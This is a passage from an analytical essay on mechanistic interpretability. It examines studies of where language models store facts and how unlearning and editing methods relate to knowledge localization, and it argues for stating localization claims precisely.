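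Another difficulty is that email addresses often contain the person's name, so a model that had completely lost an address could still guess part of it. Driver's licence numbers are a better test of recall.

### Erasure and concealment

In the example with *a*, *b* and *c*, all three ways of unlearning give the same output. But if the method changed *b* or *c*, then *a* is still 3. Later training on something else might restore *b* or undo the change to *c*, and the phone number would come back although no new text contained it. If the method set *a* to 0, someone would have to supply the number again. Changing *b* or *c* therefore conceals the fact, while setting *a* to 0 erases it, which is a reason to care about location even when two methods look equally good when judged by the model's answers.

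*LACUNA* trained the unlearned models further on other people's details, then checked how many of the 100 forgotten people's details reappeared. A large share of the email addresses came back after unlearning with AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer with SimNPO, and the fewest with the oracle. The paper concludes that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust.

Their other results weaken the link. For phone and licence numbers, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as the oracle did, although its precision was close to chance. In the larger model, no phone numbers reappeared after MemFlex was applied, although its precision was 0.500. The researchers treat this as an isolated exception. A method can evidently resist this test without concentrating its changes on the right weights. The test was also fairly mild, so a fact that did not reappear could still be in the model.

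The comparison also does not isolate the value of knowing the right weights, because the oracle differs from its rivals in its training objective and in being confined to 15% of the eligible weights. To isolate that value, the researchers would have had to run the oracle's method on a *wrong* 15%, and they did not.

### The same method in the wrong place

Lee and colleagues made that comparison in the controlled part of *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* They first trained all of a model's weights on the questions about fictitious authors that it was supposed to remember. They then taught it the remaining 10% of the questions by training only a random 10% of its value vectors. Finally, they tried to make it unlearn those questions by changing either the same value vectors or another 10% that had not been used to learn them.

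The choice of region made almost no difference. Four unlearning methods, each tested in two models, gave eight comparisons of how well the model forgot the unwanted answers while preserving the others. The right region scored higher in four and lower in four. The average scores ranged from 0.437 to 0.639, and the two regions did not differ by more than 0.007 in any comparison.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether these methods failed to benefit from their advantage because they aim only at the final answer. In Llama, they adjusted the chosen value vectors until the output of every MLP layer resembled that of the model before it learned the unwanted answers. Adjusting the wrong region could reproduce those outputs about as well as adjusting the right one, much as *c* can cancel *ab* without any change to *a*.

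This seems to contradict *LACUNA*, but the experiments differ in several ways:

| | Lee and colleagues | *LACUNA* |
|---|---|---|
| Where the facts to forget went | 10% of the value vectors | 15% of the eligible weights |
| Facts to remember | Learned earlier, with all weights free to change | Planted in separate weights |
| What the right region competed with | An equally large wrong region | Other unlearning methods |
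| Data on what to remember, during unlearning | Not used | Used by the oracle |
| Test of whether answers come back | No | Yes |

Lee and colleagues found that changing the weights chosen to hold a fact is no better for changing a model's answers than changing weights elsewhere. *LACUNA* doesn't test that claim. Its most distinctive result is about whether removed answers return, which Lee and colleagues didn't measure. Both results could easily be true if changes to the chosen weights tend to erase a fact and changes elsewhere tend to conceal it. Adding the recovery test to Lee and colleagues' design would check this, and I expect it would be more informative than another comparison of answers.

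The size of the region may matter too. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compares modules chosen by a causal method with the same number of random modules, in models not trained to keep knowledge in particular weights. With few modules, intervening on the chosen ones usually lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge much more than intervening on the random ones, but the difference shrank in several cases with many modules. A tenth of all value vectors could give enough freedom that almost any region of that size would work, in which case Lee and colleagues' result would not extend to much smaller regions.

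### Keeping facts apart

The oracle in *LACUNA* had another advantage, because it changed only the forget groups' weights and information about the people to remember had been planted in other weights. In Lee and colleagues' models, the right region could also contain answers worth preserving, so changing only that region did not protect them.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested the effect of separation with an unlearning method that was not given the location of any knowledge. They trained six models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. During some of the training steps, articles on biology could change only one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. The share of steps with this restriction ranged from none in one model to all in another. The activations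 for biology and other topics grew more distinct as that share increased.

Wybitul and colleagues then made each model unlearn biology. At the same level of forgetting, the ordinary model lost about four times as much on other topics as the models with the best separation under two unlearning methods, and 1.3 times as much under a third, where the error margins overlapped. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the training procedure may also have changed other properties of the models. Still, it looks as if storing facts in separate places can help an unlearning method that isn't given their locations.

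They adapted their training procedure from *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which describes how to train a model so that some of its knowledge can be removed later. Texts on the unwanted subject update only a reserved set of weights. For texts on other subjects, the program sets the reserved weights to zero while the model makes its predictions, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

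*LACUNA* restricts updates in a similar way, but has no equivalent of running the network without the reserved weights. That step matters for claiming that a set of weights is where some knowledge is kept, because it discourages the rest of the network from depending on those weights for anything else and makes removing them a more informative test.

Moving knowledge that a model already has is harder. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) attempts this in mixture-of-experts models by training hazardous material into experts that a developer can later remove. Ordinary text trains only the original experts, and the router can't send it to the removable ones. The rationale is that the hazardous knowledge in the original experts then "loses its support and decays". But restricting new updates doesn't by itself delete old ones, and the attention layers, which can also retain facts,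 stay frozen during this training. Removing the new experts therefore may not remove everything the model knew about the subject.

### Editing the lookup or the output

A mask determines where training puts a fact, but it doesn't show what those weights do when the model recalls it. This may be why Guo and colleagues, working with ordinary models, got more robust edits at the layers that look up an athlete's sport than at places chosen by causal tracing. They call causal tracing and similar methods "output tracing" because they rank components by their effect on the final answer, which tends to favour components that turn a retrieved fact into an answer.

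Probes could still read an athlete's old sport from the early layers of models edited at places chosen by output tracing, with accuracy peaking near 100%. In models edited at the lookup layers, the old sport was much less readable and the new one appeared earlier. Part of this difference follows from layer order, since an edit can't affect activations in earlier layers. But that is also a good reason to describe edits in later layers as concealment, because the old sport remains available for some other route to the output.

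Their recovery test supports the same conclusion. After edits at the lookup layers, it recovered only about 20% of the old answers. Guessing among the three sports would give the right answer about a third of the time, so this result is not evidence that the old knowledge survived.

The evidence from CounterFact is less complete. Its answers are too varied for simple probes, so Guo and colleagues first looked for the components that act directly on the output, then for the MLP layers that feed them. Edits to those MLP layers carried over best to multiple-choice questions and paraphrases. But the recovery test was uninformative, because hardly any of the old answers came back regardless of where the edits were made. Their case for erasure therefore rests mainly on a task with three possible answers.

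### A small model with its own memory

*Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (Niu, 2026) examined small networks trained on about 40,000 artificial facts. Some of the networks had a separate memory of 128 experts, which they used several times while computing an answer. Nobody assigned facts to experts, but through training, recall came to depend mostly on the memory. With the memory switched off, recall fell from 99.8% to 33%, so the rest of the network had also learned many facts.

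Niu defines a fact's "site" by a procedure. It is the most active row of values in the expert that the network mainly uses when it reads the fact. To test whether edits at such sites carry over to consequences, Niu used questions with two steps. Suppose that Anna works for a firm in Oslo, and an edit moves Anna to a firm in Lisbon. The network should then also change its answer about the city of Anna's employer. Some of the networks had a "loop", which means that they ran the same few layers repeatedly. Niu counted only edits that had succeeded on the fact itself:

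| Network | Edits that carry over, range across five training runs |
|---|---|
| Memory and loop | 78–92% |
| Memory only | 71–96% |
| Loop only | 4–30% |
| Neither | 0–3% |

The networks with a memory read the same site for the direct question and the two-step one, at least in the version with a loop, where Niu checked, so one edit can change both answers. In the networks without a memory, Niu edited the MLP layers. Every edit succeeded on the fact itself, but few carried over to the two-step question. Those networks may keep a separate copy of the fact for two-step questions, or the edit may have missed the place that both kinds of question use.

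Even in this simple system, removing a part is an unreliable way to find where the facts are stored. Setting the experts' weights to zero left 2.0% of recall, and setting the router's weights to zero left 1.3%. Removing the router did more damage, but the router is too small to hold all the facts. Its 98,304 weights could hold about 200,000 bits at 2 bits each, while 40,000 facts with roughly 2,000 possible answers need about 440,000. The router probably directs each input to the weights that hold the relevant fact, so recall fails without it.

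## Well-known conclusions restated in exact terms

A researcher who saw recall collapse when Niu disabled the router would have observed a real effect, but would have been wrong to report that the router "stores" the facts. Many published claims about where language models keep facts similarly use a verb that the experiment doesn't support, and most of them could be corrected by describing the experiment more fully.

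### What a complete claim includes

A reader can check a claim about localization, or compare it with another one, only if it states five things. The early site that Meng and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL gives an example of each:

| What the claim has to state | The early site in GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|
| The fact and the prompts | 1,000 facts that the model completed correctly, one prompt each |
| The kind of localization | Causal, tested for sufficiency |
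| The units, and how many | Ten adjacent MLP layers out of 48, at the subject's last token |
| The intervention and the score | Noise on the subject, then restoration of the layers' outputs; the right answer's probability rose by up to 6.6 points on average |
| The comparison | Ten attention layers at the same token, which gave 1.6 points |

Leaving out a row usually makes the result sound stronger than it is. Without the number of layers, for instance, a reader may think that restoring one MLP layer had this effect, when restoring a single layer has only a weak effect. Without the first row, a reader may assume that the result holds for paraphrases.

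Reporting how the effect changes with the number of units is better still. In an invented example, restoring one layer recovers 10% of the lost probability, ten layers 60% and twenty layers 65%. The reader would learn that about ten layers account for most of the recovery, which no single figure could show. The researcher also has to say what counts as one unit, since ten layers, ten neurons and ten directions are very different amounts of a model.

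### The assumptions behind a causal claim

A paper can describe an experiment fully without explaining why the effect supports its conclusion. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that papers should give this explanation explicitly, as economics papers do. For example, an economist who says that a training course raised wages has to explain why the people who took it are comparable to those who didn't, because more ambitious people may have been more likely to enroll. Comparability is an example of what economists call an identification assumption. If such assumptions hold, the difference in wages can be attributed to the course.

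Activation patching, the family of methods that includes causal tracing, also depends on three assumptions listed by Lin and Liu: that the chosen components account for all the causal routes to the behaviour, that patching doesn't activate a normally inactive route, and that the score reflects the property of interest. Each could fail in the Space Needle example. A restored vector might produce "Seattle" through a normally inactive path, like the one in Makelov and colleagues' copying network. The score is also doubtful if probability and logit difference identify different tokens.

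Lin and Liu want researchers to state in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and, if so, what strategy supports it. In the main text, researchers should then number their assumptions and, for each core assumption, give a test, an analysis of what happens if it is violated, or a result that would count against it. They should also discuss how the conclusions would change.

To see how far current practice is from this, they examined ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probing and causal abstraction (which matches a network's activations to the variables of a simpler causal model). The paper by Meng and colleagues was not among them. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part, and none ran a test that could have shown an assumption was false. Five treated a good score on some validation measure as support for a causal claim without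 saying what else the claim required, and three more did so in part. The other two were mainly about how such methods fail.

In a larger audit, two people coded 30 papers from only their titles, abstracts and publication details. They found that 19 or 26 papers, depending on how disagreements were settled, put a validation score in place of an assumption. They found no section dedicated to assumptions in any paper, but that result was almost guaranteed, because an abstract can hardly show whether the main text has one. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the coders read only abstracts, yet they call the missing sections their robust finding.

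The coders also often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on whether it relied on a validation score instead. A later recoding agreed even less with the settled ratings, at 0.08 and 0.25. Lin and Liu take the low agreement on disclosure as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but an unclear coding rule would also lower agreement.

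Lin and Liu are also a little too hard on one of their main examples, Kevin Wang and colleagues' 2023 study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about John and Mary. They complain that Wang and colleagues never considered the possibility of parallel pathways, but the study did identify backup heads, as Hochman and colleagues mention.

Lin and Liu chose their sample deliberately and say it can't show how common the problem is. Their main argument is that a causal claim needs assumptions whether or not anyone writes them down. This seems sound to me, and it doesn't depend on the counts.

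### A stress test for attention heads

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, shows how misleading it can be to report only some kinds of test on a component. The paper ran several kinds on the same attention heads in Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using short computations such as adding to a clock time or finding the largest of several numbers.

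Switching off five selected heads in Qwen cut the probability of the right answer on time-arithmetic prompts to about 15% of its former value, a fall of 1.875 in its natural logarithm. The largest such fall on other kinds of prompt was 0.486. The heads were therefore necessary for time arithmetic and fairly specific to it. A simple classifier identified a prompt's task type from the activations of Qwen's selected heads with 77–91% accuracy. Restoring the leading head's activation at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from switching that head off.

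Despite this evidence, the head's activation apparently carries something general about the prompt rather than an instruction to add or subtract. When Quirke copied the activation from a prompt that asked for addition into a matched prompt that asked for subtraction, the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209. But copying between prompts that asked for the *same* operation raised it even more, by 1.338.

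Quirke also lists eight heads or groups of heads that were necessary, readable and repairable in this way, but none of their operations transferred to another prompt. One head in Llama repaired all the damage in its own prompt, but copying its activation into a different prompt changed the log-probability by only 0.001.

These failures don't prove that the models lack a portable instruction for addition. Quirke checked the method on a vector already known to carry a task. When the prompt left the task open, injecting the vector raised the success rate from 27% to 80%. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite, the vector had no effect, and the experiments on heads used this harder setup. Quirke also trained three tiny networks to add and subtract. In one, an injected state could override the prompt, raising success from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the best control. The other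 two never formed a strong state of this kind. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Quirke therefore concludes only that the kinds of evidence disagree under these interventions, and that other components might still carry the operation.

Neuroscientists have long known that showing a part matters is different from showing what it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of zebra finches. Briefly silencing one region of a finch's brain stops its song at once, but a finch with permanent damage to that region recovers its song. Sudden silencing also disrupts regions downstream, so it exaggerates the silenced region's own role. Switching off part of a language model could mislead researchers in the same way.

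Quirke used factual prompts only for comparison, so the study has no direct result about where models keep facts, but its transfer test would be easy to adapt. If an MLP layer's output at "Needle" carries the Space Needle's city, copying that output into a sentence about the Colosseum should make the model more likely to place the Colosseum in Seattle, without changing its answer about when the Colosseum was built. Copying the output from another Seattle landmark should work about as well. If the date changes too, the output more likely carries the Space Needle's identity than just its city.

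### Five published claims

The table below applies these standards to five well-known claims. A claim stands if the measurement supports it as quoted, narrows if the measurement supports only a weaker version, and falls if the experiment did not test it.

| Words at issue | What the researchers measured | Exact restatement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues: "an important role for mid-layer feed-forward modules in storing factual associations" | Tracing effects, and the success of edits at different layers | Restoring middle MLP outputs at the subject's last token helps to bring back the right answer, and an editor can write a new answer into one of these layers | Narrows |
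| Hase and colleagues, describing Dai and colleagues: knowledge neurons "have localized a specific fact" | The right answer's probability after suppressing or amplifying selected neurons in BERT | A few neurons at the blank affect the right answer more than other highly active neurons do | Narrows |
| Hase and colleagues: layers where "the edited fact is not actually stored" | Tracing effects and edit scores for 652 facts | Edits can succeed at layers where restoring activations has little effect | Falls |
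| Hochman and colleagues: "factual knowledge is stored in a distributed and non-localized manner" | Which layers have to process the subject before the model can answer | Most answers need several layers to process the subject, and a different set of layers often works too | Narrows |
| *LACUNA*: "the weights responsible for knowledge storage" | Nothing after the fact: the researchers chose which weights the texts about each person could change | The model learned these people's details by changing these weights | Stands |

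Meng and colleagues write in their introduction that middle MLP layers "can store factual associations". This is a claim about what an editor can put in those layers, and their edits support it as worded. The sentence in the abstract suggests that the layers also held the facts before any edit, which a successful edit can't show.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" uses "factual association" to mean only one direction of a fact. The paper states that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" are stored separately, so changing both takes two edits.

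The claim about knowledge neurons has to be narrowed because of the word "specific". Facts with the same relation share some of their neurons, and suppressing the neurons often leaves the right answer ranked first. The evidence from editing is even weaker outside BERT. When Meng and colleagues edited knowledge neurons in GPT-2 XL, the false answer was more likely than the true one in 28.7% of CounterFact records, up from 22.2% before the edit. The edit formula may be at fault, as well as the choice of neurons.

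Hase and colleagues found that, in the two models they tested, a fact's own trace barely helps to predict where an edit to it will succeed. This result stands if "stored" means stored "as measured by Causal Tracing", a qualification they include in some places. Elsewhere they ask why edits succeed at layers where the fact "is not actually stored". That wording is unsupported, because tracing did not test what the weights at those layers held.

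A claim can become stronger as papers cite one another. Meng and colleagues traced activations, but Hase and colleagues later summarized this line of work as localizing facts "to specific model weights". A reader could easily conclude from that summary that other weights don't store those facts.

Hochman and colleagues have good evidence that answers take several layers of processing. Stated exactly, their claim is narrower, because some of those layers may only prepare the subject for a lookup elsewhere, as they acknowledge when they list the jobs a layer could do.

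The claim in *LACUNA* stands because the researchers chose the location before training. A classifier that looked for a recognizable mark left on the weights by the restricted training scored 0.485, where random guessing would score 0.438, so an unlearning method probably can't find the right weights just by spotting unusual ones. But the claim covers only invented people in two specially trained models. It also covers only how the weights were trained, and other weights may be just as necessary for producing an answer. The researchers concede that in ordinary models memory "may not always be very localized".

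AlphaEdit's precision of 0.500 in *LACUNA* is a result about editing early and middle layers, and doesn't test whether causal tracing could have found the planted weights. *LACUNA* classes AlphaEdit among methods that use causal tracing to find where information is stored and then edit there, but it did not run causal tracing on its own models. It relied on the choice of AlphaEdit's developers, who had targeted those layers.

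### Which disagreements are real

Some well-known disagreements disappear once the claims are exact. Meng and colleagues report that tracing effects are, on average, largest in the middle MLP layers. Hase and colleagues report how single facts vary around that average, with many having their largest effects in other layers. Both findings can be true of the same model, although the papers seem to disagree about where facts are stored. Making the claims exact also resolves the puzzle of how anyone can edit a fact where it isn't stored.

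Hochman and colleagues present their result as a correction to the view that facts are stored in specific MLP layers. The result would contradict that view only if it showed which weights store the fact, because a model can store a fact in one matrix and still need several layers to produce the answer.

Other disagreements remain because they are about what the models do. It is unclear whether the early site adds facts about the subject or mainly works out which subject it is. In a relevant experiment, Hochman and colleagues inserted the subject's vector from each layer on a path into an unrelated prompt designed to make a model write out the name of whatever the vector represents. The model wrote the full name at some point on only 12.9% of first paths in LLaMA and 9.1% in Qwen.

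If the early layers only identified the subject, we might expect the name to be readable more often, so the result counts somewhat against that view. The evidence is limited because a vector could identify Merkel for the model's later layers without being in a form that this prompt can turn into words.

Researchers also don't know whether models keep several copies of a fact. Hochman and colleagues joined the early part of a prompt's first path to the late part of its second. At least one such combination worked for 35.4% of prompts in LLaMA and 32.8% in Qwen, so different layers can evidently do the same job for many facts. Each layer may have its own copy of the link to "German", or several layers may be able to prepare the name for a single lookup. Deletion experiments might settle this, but a more careful definition of "stored" won't.

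Choe and colleagues' report on early attention in Qwen models conflicts with Park and Jo's, and this may be either kind of disagreement. Running the same procedure on the models from both studies would show whether any conflict remains.

### The case for loose words

One good argument against insisting on exact terms is that researchers in a young science don't yet know which distinctions matter. Hu and colleagues say that neuroscientists started with broad questions, such as how the brain recognizes objects, and at first offered cells that respond to faces as an answer. They only gradually separated what a cell responds to from how a whole population of cells carries information and how later regions use it. If they had been required to define "represent" first, they would have had little basis for choosing a definition.

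The loose word "stored" has been similarly useful because it suggested an experiment. Hase and colleagues compared tracing effects with edit scores because it seemed reasonable to expect that a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it. If earlier papers had described only these two measurements, nobody would have had much reason to expect them to match, and the mismatch might have gone unnoticed for years. Testing the idea still required both exact measurements, and the confusion afterwards came from using "stored" again to describe the result.

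So I think the argument works against demanding a definition of storage in advance, but not against asking for the five items in the first table. A paper can call its results evidence about storage, then say in the next sentence which activations the experimenters restored. Hu and colleagues don't want their principles to become "a static checklist", because they think researchers should revisit earlier questions as evidence comes in. But they also say that every conclusion about a mechanism depends on how it was measured, which is a reason to report the measurement. Lin and Liu warn that compulsory sections on assumptions could become boilerplate. The five items are harder to fill with boilerplate because they mostly describe what the experimenters did.

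Another objection is that tying a definition to one procedure makes it impossible to compare methods. Gillies pointed out that operational definitions in general leave no way to ask whether the procedure is valid. This is correct, and a good reason to keep a common word for what the different methods are meant to find.

Joshi and colleagues separate the quantity a researcher wants from the procedure that estimates it. For the Space Needle, the quantity could be the smallest set of weights whose removal leaves the model unable to give the tower's city under any wording, but still able to give the tower's height. This definition doesn't depend on how the weights are found, so researchers can judge tracing, gradients and probes against it. It isn't perfect, because the smallest set includes both copies of the fact if the model has two, and there may be no such set if the fact shares all its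 weights with others. In either case, though, researchers would learn something about how the model stores the fact.

Joshi and colleagues also explain why it would be unwise to define a word by the tools now available. If one iron filing is magnetized and another is not, someone who can only look at them and weigh them cannot tell which is which, but someone with a magnet can. Likewise, tracing and editing may give the same results for two models that keep a fact in quite different ways, and nobody can be sure which future experiment will distinguish them.

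The choice of unit raises the same problem. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same model can find different individual features that together cover much the same subspace. Under a definition tied to single features, these results would conflict, even though the structure is the same each time under a broader description.

The most practical objection is that a tool can be useful before researchers agree on the concepts behind it. Barez and colleagues list "pragmatic interpretability" as one of six research orientations in the field, and its supporters judge methods by how well they do on a measurable task. Joshi and colleagues mention that concepts extracted from a model have helped chess grandmasters improve. ROME reliably changes answers, although researchers still disagree about what it shows. An engineer who wants a model to use a company's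 new name can test the edit on the questions that customers ask, and doesn't need to know where the old name was. Lin and Liu accept this, since their rules apply only to papers that make causal claims.

However, the tests have to resemble the eventual use. Joshi and colleagues describe probes that predict a behaviour accurately even though pushing the activations in the probe's direction doesn't reliably change it. They also describe circuits whose removal suppresses a behaviour on the test data but not on different data. Deleting private information is harder than renaming a company, because the developer can't try every prompt or every kind of later training that might bring the information back. In *LACUNA*, later training brought back email addresses. Someone who promises that an address is gone therefore needs to know what the weights still hold, even though nobody can yet measure that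 reliably in an ordinary model.
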